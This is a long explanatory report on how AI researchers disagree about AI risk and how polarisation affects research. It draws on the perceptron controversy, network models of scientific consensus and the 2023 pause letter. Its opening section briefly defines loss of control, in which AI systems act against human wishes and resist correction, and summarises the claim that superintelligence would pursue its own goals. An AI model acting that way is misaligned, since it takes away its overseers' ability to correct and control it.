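# How AI researchers disagree about risk, and what their disagreement does to the science

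## What the dispute is about, and what polarisation means

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous their technology is. Some think it will kill everyone unless governments stop its development. Others think this is a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI already does, and many hold neither view. These researchers often trained in the same departments and work from the same published evidence, and some have been friends for decades, yet at times they treat each other as deluded, corrupt or frightened. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli noted in *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) that when the big AI conferences began to ask for statements on the ethical impact of papers, the argument sometimes descended into name-calling and threats of "cancellation".

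Eight documented cases follow. The earliest is a quarrel over neural networks that began in 1958, and the latest is a run of resignations from AI laboratories in autumn 2026. The cases concern how people conducted the dispute, and they don't settle whether the worried or the unworried are right about the risk.

### The questions in dispute

Much of the argument starts from *timelines*, or forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level people most often name is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental work. Authors define AGI differently, so two people who give different dates for it may be forecasting different events. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites many earlier critics who dispute the scientific standing of claims about AGI, the motives behind those claims, and the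 meanings of "intelligence" and "generality".

People who agree on a date can still disagree about what happens next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two positions on "takeoff", the speed at which abilities improve. On the gradual view, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put forward in 2018, AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, so everyone can see it coming. On the rapid view, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, systems that automate much of AI research could start a feedback loop that fits years of progress into months or weeks. Neither view settles how fast companies and governments will use the new abilities, so someone can consistently expect a rapid takeoff and a slow effect on the economy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February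 by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also covers cases in which humans deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and cases in which AI gradually gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. Loss of control is one source of *existential risk*, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

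*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The highest figure that Morris (2026) reports in *VET* is nearly 100%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given 10%, 20% and 50% on different occasions, which suggests that people can hold these numbers loosely. Critics in several camps object that P(doom) is subjective and unscientific.

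Researchers also disagree about which dangers deserve attention first. *Present harms* are damage that deployed AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance or harm to vulnerable users. Misuse, such as using AI to build a weapon or break into a computer network, does not require a loss of control. In this report, *safety researchers* work mainly on catastrophic risk and on the control and alignment of advanced AI (alignment means getting a system to do what people want). *Ethics researchers* work mainly on fairness, accountability and present harms. Both names are a bit unfair. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that biased policing software is a safety matter for the people it harms, and that concern for future generations is an ethical view.

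Finally, people disagree about what to do. Proposals range from a complete halt to building as fast as possible, with regulation and voluntary testing in between. Bengio's team describes an "evidence dilemma" behind many of these choices. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. Two people with the same risk estimate can therefore disagree about policy because one worries more about ineffective rules and the other about delay.

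Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, to study which of these questions divides people most. They used language models to break each guest's argument about AI risk into premises of five kinds: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and marked the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. On existential risk, beliefs about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%. Current facts made up a larger share of the premises, 39%.

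One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI control. LeCun expects AI abilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to appear as they always have. He expects people to have AI assistants that screen out manipulative AI, much as a filter screens out spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would take the most complex software ever written, with no bugs, for a century or more, and that humanity would get no second attempt. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether abilities will come slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a failure. Each of those is a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute.

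The result deserves some caution because podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and people leave their values unstated more often than their factual beliefs. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, which helps with the second problem but makes the finding depend on the models' guesses. They also compared optimists with pessimists, not safety researchers with ethics researchers. Bristow and colleagues do see a difference of values between those last two groups. Safety research tends to aim to help the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research tends to focus on those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

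### More than two sides

Newspapers often describe a contest between optimists and "doomers". Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, built the VET framework to sort public statements about AI more finely, along three dimensions. *Valence* is whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad. *Effectiveness* is how capable and reliable the speaker thinks it is. *Trajectory* is how fast the speaker expects AI to advance, be adopted and affect society, which can happen at different speeds. Morris uses the framework to identify four common narratives in American media.

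| Morris's name | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Some people she associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | positive | strong | fast | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen |
| Doom | negative | strong | fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Geoffrey Hinton |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow | Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, Gary Marcus |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Rodney Brooks |

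The names are hers, and few of the people in the table would choose them. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, would say that delay leads to deaths and that regulation could create a cartel of approved companies. He thinks everyone should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", a phrase quoted in Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023). Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent system would develop its own goals, be able to defeat humans in pursuing them, and be too complex for anyone to control.

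Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, argue that language models produce fluent text without understanding, and that companies mislead the public by calling this intelligence. Marcus, a psychologist, objects more narrowly to the current technique, which he thinks will fail. He thinks systems with explicit knowledge and logic would do better. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity, which mattered enormously but took decades to spread.

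Morris finds it odd that critics in the "Denial" group call AI ineffective and also fear its rapid adoption. But the two claims are compatible, because a hiring tool that doesn't work does more damage as more employers buy it. Her evidence also shows that her categories classify statements better than they classify people. Altman and Amodei appear under both Hype and Doom. Both run AI companies and have written essays about the abundance they expect AI to bring, and both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

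In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen groups people by their beliefs and by their social ties through shared events, funders, online forums and camaraderie. (He discloses that a major funder of AI safety work pays for the centre that employs him.) His tribes include the AI safety community, the ethics and bias community, and the "effective accelerationists", whose outlook the technology wing of the American right has since absorbed. He also describes people who hold a position without belonging to a tribe. He observes that nobody holds conferences or lobbies for the idea that AI is a normal technology, and that many academic computer scientists doubt that AGI is near without sharing any creed about it.

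The safety community is itself divided over the AI company Anthropic. People close to Yudkowsky tend to see it as a hypocrite that builds what it warns about. People close to the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, tend to see it as a cautious company that can do the necessary research and raise the alarm because it works at the frontier. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark asked members to say which of two camps they belonged to, and described one as racing to superintelligence "safely". One reader objected in a reply that sorting people this way makes them hold on to positions they might otherwise have quietly changed.

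Writers differ on how many factions there are, and no classification covers everyone. Bristow and colleagues list questions that cut across all the factions, such as whether AI companies hold undemocratic power and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. No camp fits a researcher who expects AGI soon, thinks rogue AI is unlikely, and fears most what a few companies will do with the technology.

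### Disagreement, belief polarisation and affective polarisation

Disagreement means only that people hold different views on a question. *Belief polarisation* means that opinions have gathered at opposite ends with few people in between, or are moving apart over time. *Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of people because of the camp they belong to, regardless of how far apart the beliefs are.

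Two invented groups of ten researchers illustrate the difference. In the first group, the P(doom) figures are 15, 18, 18, 20, 20, 20, 20, 22, 22 and 25%. In the second, five people say 2% and five say 38%. Both groups average 20%, but two members picked at random differ by about 3 percentage points on average in the first group and by 20 in the second. The second group is polarised in its beliefs, and every member is 18 points away from its average. If the first group turned into the second over a few years, a survey that published only averages would show no change.

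Those figures don't measure how well the researchers get on. The five at 2% and the five at 38% might share an office and write papers together about why they differ. Members of the clustered group might loathe each other, and the person at 25% might be convinced that the person at 15% has sold out. In practice, the two wings of the safety community agree that powerful AI is probably coming soon and could end badly, yet Justen reports unresolved grievances and persistent online attacks between them. He also mentions that the *AI 2027* forecasters, who expect superintelligence soon, wrote a joint piece with Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't.

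Political scientists worked out this distinction while studying American voters. Some held that voters' policy views had grown more extreme, others that most voters remained moderate. *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes) proposed measuring polarisation by social distance, roughly how close a person is willing to get to members of the other party. Mason (2015) described an electorate that "may agree on many things, but nonetheless cannot get along". Researchers now also ask people to rate the other side's character, or to rate their feelings towards that side on a "feeling thermometer" from cold to warm. A comparable question for AI researchers would be whether they would hire or write a paper with someone from the other camp.

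The two kinds of polarisation are related. In the mathematical model of *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025), opinions that move apart around the boundary between two groups always raise the average animosity between them. Other changes in opinion can raise it too, so hostility in a field does not by itself show that beliefs have split. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) uses the term *false polarisation* for an exaggerated sense of the distance between groups, and links it to stronger resentment even where the real differences are moderate. All of this work concerns mass politics, and the findings may apply only in part to a research field, which is much smaller and whose members can read each other's papers.

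### What a label is evidence of

Words such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" are common in the dispute, as are ruder ones. Critics of safety research have called it a fetish and a pseudo-religion. People on the other side have dismissed work on bias as "pet issues" or a squabble over status.

An observation supports a claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Irritated colleagues, who have no way of knowing the real chance of an AI catastrophe, will call worried researchers doomers whether that chance is 1% or 40%. Hearing the word should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of the risk, though it does reveal something about relations between the speaker and those researchers. At most, an insult from a well-informed person shows that this person thinks the risk is low, and they could say so directly, with a number and reasons that others can check.

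Labels are only rough evidence, even of hostility. The effective accelerationists chose their own name. Kaste (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, used "AI Doomers", in quotation marks, as a handy term for a group his listeners might have heard of, and Koçak and colleagues use "doomers" in an academic paper with no apparent malice. Whether a label is hostile depends on who applies it, to whom and in what tone. Better evidence comes from how people treat each other and what they say when asked directly about the other camp.

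### Three questions for every case

How did people express the disagreement, and how did each side see the other? What did people lose by changing their minds? How did the disagreement affect the research?

People may perceive a disagreement differently from how it was expressed. A researcher whose work draws a technical objection in a journal may take it as an attack, and outsiders may see a feud in what the participants consider an ordinary argument.

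People do change their minds about AI risk, sometimes completely. In 1998 Yudkowsky still wanted humanity to reach the technological singularity as fast as possible. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sharply criticised Yudkowsky's institute in print in 2012, and four years later his foundation made the risks of advanced AI an official focus of its grants. Both men moved towards a community that was growing around them, which presumably made the change easier. Someone who would lose friends, a job or a reputation for good judgement by switching sides has more reason to keep their view, or to change it and say nothing.

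Effects on research are the hardest to establish. Hostility might deprive a promising approach of money and students, or it might prompt people to test each other's claims. One possible sign is *homophily*, the tendency of people to form ties, such as co-authorship, with others of their own group. High homophily can mean that the camps avoid each other, or only that people who study the same problem work together. One deliberate response to division is *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree design and run a study together under rules agreed in advance. It is one of several norms for productive argument tested in the cases.

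## The neural network dispute of 1958 to 1988 and how division affects research

AI researchers split into hostile camps once before, over how to build intelligent machines. One camp wanted machines to learn from examples, using neural networks made of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. The other wanted programmers to write down knowledge as symbols and rules. By about 1970 the symbolic camp had most of the money and prestige in the United States. The field neglected neural networks for many years, yet today's leading AI systems are built on them, which raises the question of how much the quarrel contributed to the neglect.

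### The perceptron and its publicity

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, published his design for the *perceptron* in 1958. The first full machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight response units. Fixed, mostly random wiring ran from the sensors to the association units. Only the connections to the response units changed during learning, and each had an adjustable strength, or *weight*. A response unit multiplied each signal it received by the connection's weight, added up the results and fired if the total reached a threshold. After a wrong answer, a training procedure changed the weights. If some setting of the weights solved a task, the procedure was mathematically guaranteed to find one in a finite number of steps.

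*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), reconstructs the dispute from documents and interviews with people on both sides. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron project, which it was funding, to the press in Washington. A perceptron simulated on an IBM computer correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 cases. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

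The demonstration was much narrower than that. The perceptron treated two pictures as similar if they covered nearly the same sensors, so it could distinguish left from right but could not have sorted triangles from squares scattered across the field. Rosenblatt later compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged them. He told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and in 1959 he wrote that his machine was capable of original ideas.

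Rosenblatt's critics were scathing. One told the historian Pamela McCorduck that he was "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". The best-known critic was Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had been at the Bronx High School of Science with Rosenblatt and had also worked on neural networks. People in computing remembered the two men's arguments at conferences as entertainment. Charles Rosen, who worked on a neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), told Olazaran that Minsky's group considered both Rosen's work and Rosenblatt's a waste of time. Rosenblatt was politer in print and called Minsky "the loyal opposition".

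Extravagant predictions were attributed to both camps. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, though he denied having said it.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Around 1963 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just joined him at MIT, set out to establish exactly what perceptrons could not do. Their book, *Perceptrons*, came out in 1969. The example people usually remember from the dispute is the "exclusive or" function (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise.

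A single response unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, has weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t. It fires when the weighted total of its inputs is at least t. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes "and", because it fires only when both inputs are 1. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions.

| Inputs | The unit should | So the numbers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
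| both off | stay silent | 0 < t |
| only the first on | fire | w₁ ≥ t |
| only the second on | fire | w₂ ≥ t |
| both on | stay silent | w₁ + w₂ < t |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t is larger than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can succeed.

Adding one unit, now called a *hidden unit*, between the inputs and the output removes the problem. The hidden unit can be set to fire only when both inputs are on, and to send a signal of −2 to an output unit with a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit receives a total of 1 and fires. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and when both are off it also receives 0, so it does not fire in either case.

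Minsky and Papert's theorems concerned larger versions of this difficulty. *Parity* is the question of whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd, and XOR is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives signals from every point in the picture. An association unit in the Mark 1 could take signals from at most 40 of the 400 sensors. They also showed that perceptrons with limited wiring cannot in general tell whether a figure is in one piece.

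Those results are mathematical and still hold. They left open whether networks with several layers of adjustable weights would do better. Researchers already knew that hidden units could represent functions such as XOR, but they had no good way to train those units, because they could not tell from a wrong output which hidden unit had caused the error. Minsky and Papert offered an intuitive judgment, without proof, that the extension to more layers would prove "sterile".

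### How support drained away and came back

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the popular account, in which the 1969 book ended neural network research, is itself a product of the dispute. People took the book's proofs to show that the whole approach had to be abandoned, and he attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which was becoming an institution with its own funding and figures of authority. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) sets out the distinction behind his argument, between an "official-history mode" of describing a controversy and a "research-area mode". Specialists agreed less about what the results meant than the official history suggests.

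The dates support him. A review by J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in 1961, eight years before *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train earlier layers and how to separate a figure from its background. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent years trying to train networks with more than one adjustable layer but "never succeeded", Widrow told Olazaran. By the mid-1960s, both his group and the SRI group were moving to other work. Minsky's arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s, so they may well have contributed to this decline, but *Perceptrons* came too late to have started it.

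Funding was tied to the technical argument throughout. James Fleck, another historian of the field, estimates that the US Air Force and the defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supplied most American money for AI, and that ARPA alone provided about 75% over the ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated its money in a few centres that favoured the symbolic approach, and the grants also paid for computers, which were scarce. The SRI neural network group had no computer for simulations until 1964. *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, left neural networks out, and its editors wrote that progress in that approach was "barely discernible".

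Minsky said in an interview that he and Papert began their analysis when neural network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and said part of the drive came from seeing funds and effort go to applications they considered misleading. In their book, they called the motive a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception. Their motive has no bearing on whether their proofs are correct, but it may have affected how far people stretched the conclusion.

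Some researchers found it harder than others to leave neural networks. The SRI group hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's former students, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed to build a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosen recalled that it took between a year and a half and two years to get ARPA to fund the project, because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group's history. Once funded, the group became a leading centre of symbolic AI. Widrow moved on more easily, because the learning rule that he and his student Marcian Hoff had devised for neural networks worked very well in antennas. Engineers later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

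Widrow's case shows that researchers had ordinary scientific reasons to leave, since one line of work was failing and the other was succeeding. Hostility and concentrated funding probably mattered more for people who might have stayed, or for students who never started. Olazaran goes further, arguing that technical superiority cannot explain how a controversy ends, because researchers settle which approach is superior through the controversy itself. His argument is hard to accept for the parity theorem, which would be true whoever received the funding, but much more plausible for the decision to give up on networks with several layers, which the proofs did not cover.

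The missing training method was *backpropagation*. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. The calculation works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Several people had found versions of the method earlier, but it became widely known in 1986 through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Hinton, like Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, belonged to the minority that kept working on neural networks when they were unfashionable.

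Computers had improved greatly in the meantime. Each weight in the Mark 1 was an electrical control turned by a small motor, and 512 of them filled a room. Better treatment of neural network researchers in 1969 might therefore have brought the revival forward by a decade or by very little. Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with a new chapter that answered their critics. Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert, that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale.

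### Why a community can agree too quickly

Nobody can test how neural network research would have gone with more generous funding in the 1960s, but philosophers of science have built simple models of the same predicament. Kevin Zollman adapted the best known of them in 2007 from work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It uses a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to play two machines to find out which pays out more often.

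In the model, scientists choose between a familiar method, A, which works half the time, and a new method, B. B works slightly more often than A, but the scientists know only that it works either slightly more or slightly less often. Each scientist has a *credence*, the probability they assign to B being better. In every round, those with a credence above one half try B a fixed number of times, while the rest use A. They report their results to the colleagues they are in contact with, and everyone updates their credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

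The model usually ends with everyone either almost certain that B is better or less than 50% confident that it is, in which case they all use A. That error is permanent because the scientists already know how often A works, so they learn nothing about B by using it.

Suppose B works 60% of the time, and four scientists know its rate is either 60% or 40%. All four start with a credence of 0.6 that the rate is 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies these odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. Each scientist tries B ten times. Ada has bad luck and gets three successes, Ben and Dan get five each, and Cleo gets six.

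If everyone reports to everyone, each learns of 19 successes and 21 failures. If they sit in a ring and each reports only to the two neighbours, Ada and Cleo do not hear from each other, and neither do Ben and Dan.

| Scientist | Successes out of ten | New credence if all share with all | New credence in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Ben | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cleo | 6 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
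| Dan | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The fully connected group drops B after one round and never returns to it. In the ring, Cleo hasn't heard about Ada's bad run, so she keeps testing B. Suppose that all later trials of B match the average of six successes in ten. Cleo's next results bring Ben and Dan back up to 0.60, so they start testing B again, and one round later their results do the same for Ada. The ring returns to B because Cleo stayed optimistic long enough to collect more evidence.

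Slower agreement has a drawback, because with average luck in the first round, the fully connected group would have reached a credence of 0.97 immediately. The danger of premature agreement depends heavily on how noisy the evidence is. Four fully connected scientists abandon B in the first round about 7% of the time when each runs ten trials, but less than 0.01% of the time when each runs a hundred.

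This sensitivity is the main technical objection to drawing lessons from the model. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) notes that the chances of true and false consensus depend on the settings and the network. It cites Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), who found that sparse communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and little difference between the methods. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated scientists on a record of real, changing social contacts. The community could still reach the right answer, though less often on harder problems. Several comparison networks never settled on the wrong answer, which the paper attributes to their size.

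Related work suggests that the same trade-off arises beyond slot machines. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) models a world where the best action changes over time. Better communication can do harm in such a world, because everyone copies what works now and nobody notices the change. The networks that did best in the long run had a large, closely connected centre that received information through weak links from much smaller groups at the edge. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) tested groups of AI agents on reasoning tasks, keeping the agents, their first answers and the amount of interaction the same. Changing only who communicated with whom affected how fast information spread and how much diversity of opinion the group lost. Concentrated influence could help or hurt, depending on whether the influential agents were competent.

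### How mistrust can make a split permanent

Zollman's model assumes that scientists believe everything their colleagues report. People who regard each other as deluded or corrupt do not, so O'Connor and Weatherall changed the model in *Scientific Polarization* (2017) to allow for distrust. They started from the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians think a short course of antibiotics cures the infection, while a minority treat lasting symptoms with antibiotics for much longer. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but many in the majority regard the minority as quacks, and many in the minority think the majority is serving insurers or other industries. Allen Steere, who first identified the disease in the 1970s, was receiving death threats from patients by the 1990s.

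In the altered model, everyone still sees everyone's results, but each scientist doubts a result more when it comes from someone whose credence is further from their own. Let H be the hypothesis that B is better and E the result a colleague reports. P stands for the listener's probabilities before the report and P′ for those afterwards. O'Connor and Weatherall use *Jeffrey's rule*, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence:

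P′(H) = P(H given E) × P′(E) + P(H given not-E) × P′(not-E)

The listener's confidence that the report is accurate, P′(E), depends on d, the distance between the two scientists' credences, and on m, a number for how quickly trust declines with distance:

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Substituting the second formula into the first shows that when d × m is below 1, the listener moves a fraction 1 − d × m of the way towards the credence that full trust would have produced. When d × m is 1 or more, the listener doesn't move at all.

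In this example, m = 2, so people ignore anyone whose credence differs from theirs by 0.5 or more. B again works 60% of the time. Eve starts with a credence of 0.6 and tries B ten times. Frank starts with a credence of 0.2 and uses A. Eve gets seven successes, and both see this.

Eve trusts her own data completely and rises from 0.6 to 0.88. If Frank trusted her data completely too, he would rise from 0.2 to 0.56 and begin to test B himself. But he and Eve started 0.4 apart, so d × m is 0.8 and he moves only a fifth of the way, to 0.27. The gap is now 0.61, so Frank ignores her results from then on. Further successes move Eve towards certainty, while Frank continues to use A, which gives him no evidence about B. Both have seen every result and neither has lied, but they will stay split unless an unlikely run of failures brings Eve back within range.

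A small difference in starting credence can decide the outcome. In O'Connor and Weatherall's own example, the sceptic starts with a credence of 0.3. The same seven successes raise it to 0.45, and a second equally good result would raise it to slightly above 0.5.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with communities of 2 to 20 scientists. When m was zero, every community reached agreement, usually on the better method. Across all settings, 40% of runs ended in agreement on the better method, 10% in agreement on the worse one and 50% in a permanent split, which includes runs with a single holdout. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the percentages depend on which settings the simulation includes. At m = 1, trust declines but never reaches zero, so the community always agrees eventually, though it takes two or three times as long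 on average. At higher values of m, more scientists ended up believing in the worse method. In a harsher version, a distrusted colleague's good result lowers the listener's credence, and beliefs usually ended up even less accurate.

The two models are compatible if the useful kind of diversity is temporary, even though one shows the danger of agreeing too fast and the other the danger of failing to agree. Zollman's ring works because Ben and Dan listen to Cleo once she has more results, and Frank would have ruined it. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that a drawn-out split might help a community test every plausible theory, as long as people don't become too stubborn to learn from evidence they distrust.

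Complete trust would be a mistake too. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that spread selectively misleading results about smoking. In a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, communities with such a biased member do better if the others can learn to discount that member's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, which is harder than distrusting people whose conclusions one dislikes. They also suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, reasoning that each camp might trust a group whose beliefs are closer to its own than the other camp's are.

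### What happens when eminent scientists die

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 12,935 elite researchers, or "stars", and studied the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They defined small subfields around each star's recent papers, using software that matches articles by subject and ignores citations and friendships. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones around papers by stars who were still alive, matched on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age.

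The comparison is a *difference-in-differences* design. It takes the change in output in the bereaved subfields after the death and subtracts the change in the matched subfields over the same years, which removes trends common to both. Before the deaths, the two groups had followed similar trends.

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The non-collaborators' output of papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while their output of rarely cited papers did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield. These newcomers were more likely to draw on recent work and less likely to cite the star.

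Few of the stars had direct control over whether rivals were funded or published. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous figure. Growth was larger where the star had been more cited (about 13%, against 4% for less cited stars), and it tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These comparisons are correlations, and some are statistically weak.

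The study doesn't show that the dead scientists were wrong or that their fields were better off without them. The newcomers mostly worked on the same central questions and did not overturn earlier findings. Their total output did not rise, so their new papers seem to have replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because a dominant figure may help a young field build on shared methods. They also caution against applying the result to fields organised differently from the life sciences. AI research, with its expensive computers and large corporate laboratories, is surely such a field.

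The perceptron dispute differed in that Minsky and Papert were still alive and arguing when neural networks returned. In both cases, a prominent person could discourage rival work without formally controlling anything, and people might not notice what was missing until that influence weakened.

### Should rival lines of research be kept alive?

This evidence gives some support to the norm that a field should keep funding more than one approach, even after most of its researchers have decided which is better. The case for doing so is strongest when experiments are few and noisy, and when the losing side's failure may have a temporary cause, such as slow computers. It is weaker when evidence is plentiful. The rival camps also need to read and believe each other's results, or the field may fund both and learn little from having two.

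Hindsight makes the norm look better than it should. Neural networks are famous because they came back, but most abandoned ideas stay abandoned and few people write their history. A funder in 1969 could not have known whether neural networks would recover, and the models don't determine how many approaches to support or for how long. A cheap compromise is to let a few people continue on small grants, which is roughly how neural networks survived. The adaptive filters that came out of Widrow's project also show that a line of research can continue in a neighbouring field under another name.

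It is less certain that any of this applies to the argument about AI risk. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes bandit models as containing only "a very limited notion of 'argument'". The simulated scientists exchange success counts, while people who disagree about AI mostly exchange reasons, and a good reason can change a mind without any new data. More seriously, the models assume repeated trials. Method B can fail in seven laboratories and succeed in the eighth, but humanity cannot measure the risk of superintelligence by building one ten times and counting how many cause a catastrophe.

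Parts of the dispute do allow repeated trials. Researchers can measure how often a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model, or whether forecasts of new abilities come true. For these questions, the case for having rival groups try rival methods is much the same as in other sciences. But the trials use today's systems, and the camps disagree about how far the results apply to more capable ones. The norm of backing rival methods also doesn't help where everyone must live with one choice, such as a government's decision to halt the development of advanced AI or let it proceed. A funding agency, by contrast, could have supported both Rosenblatt and Minsky in the same year.

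## The open letters of 2023 and the division between safety and ethics researchers

Many safety researchers and many ethics researchers distrust the companies that build the largest AI systems and want governments to regulate them. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, both groups received unusual public attention, and they argued with each other publicly.

### The exchange of spring 2023

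The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation co-founded by Max Tegmark, published the first of the letters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 2,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, had signed by the end of the month, and the count later passed 31,000.

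The letter cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They warned that people who imagine a mind behind a language model's fluent text will trust it too much. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. The four did not want their work used to support a letter about "powerful digital minds", and they published a reply on 31 March.

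In their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they thought the letter's language exaggerated what the products could do and shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it "a dangerous ideology". They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell alleged self-interest more directly, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted a narrative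 that benefits the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

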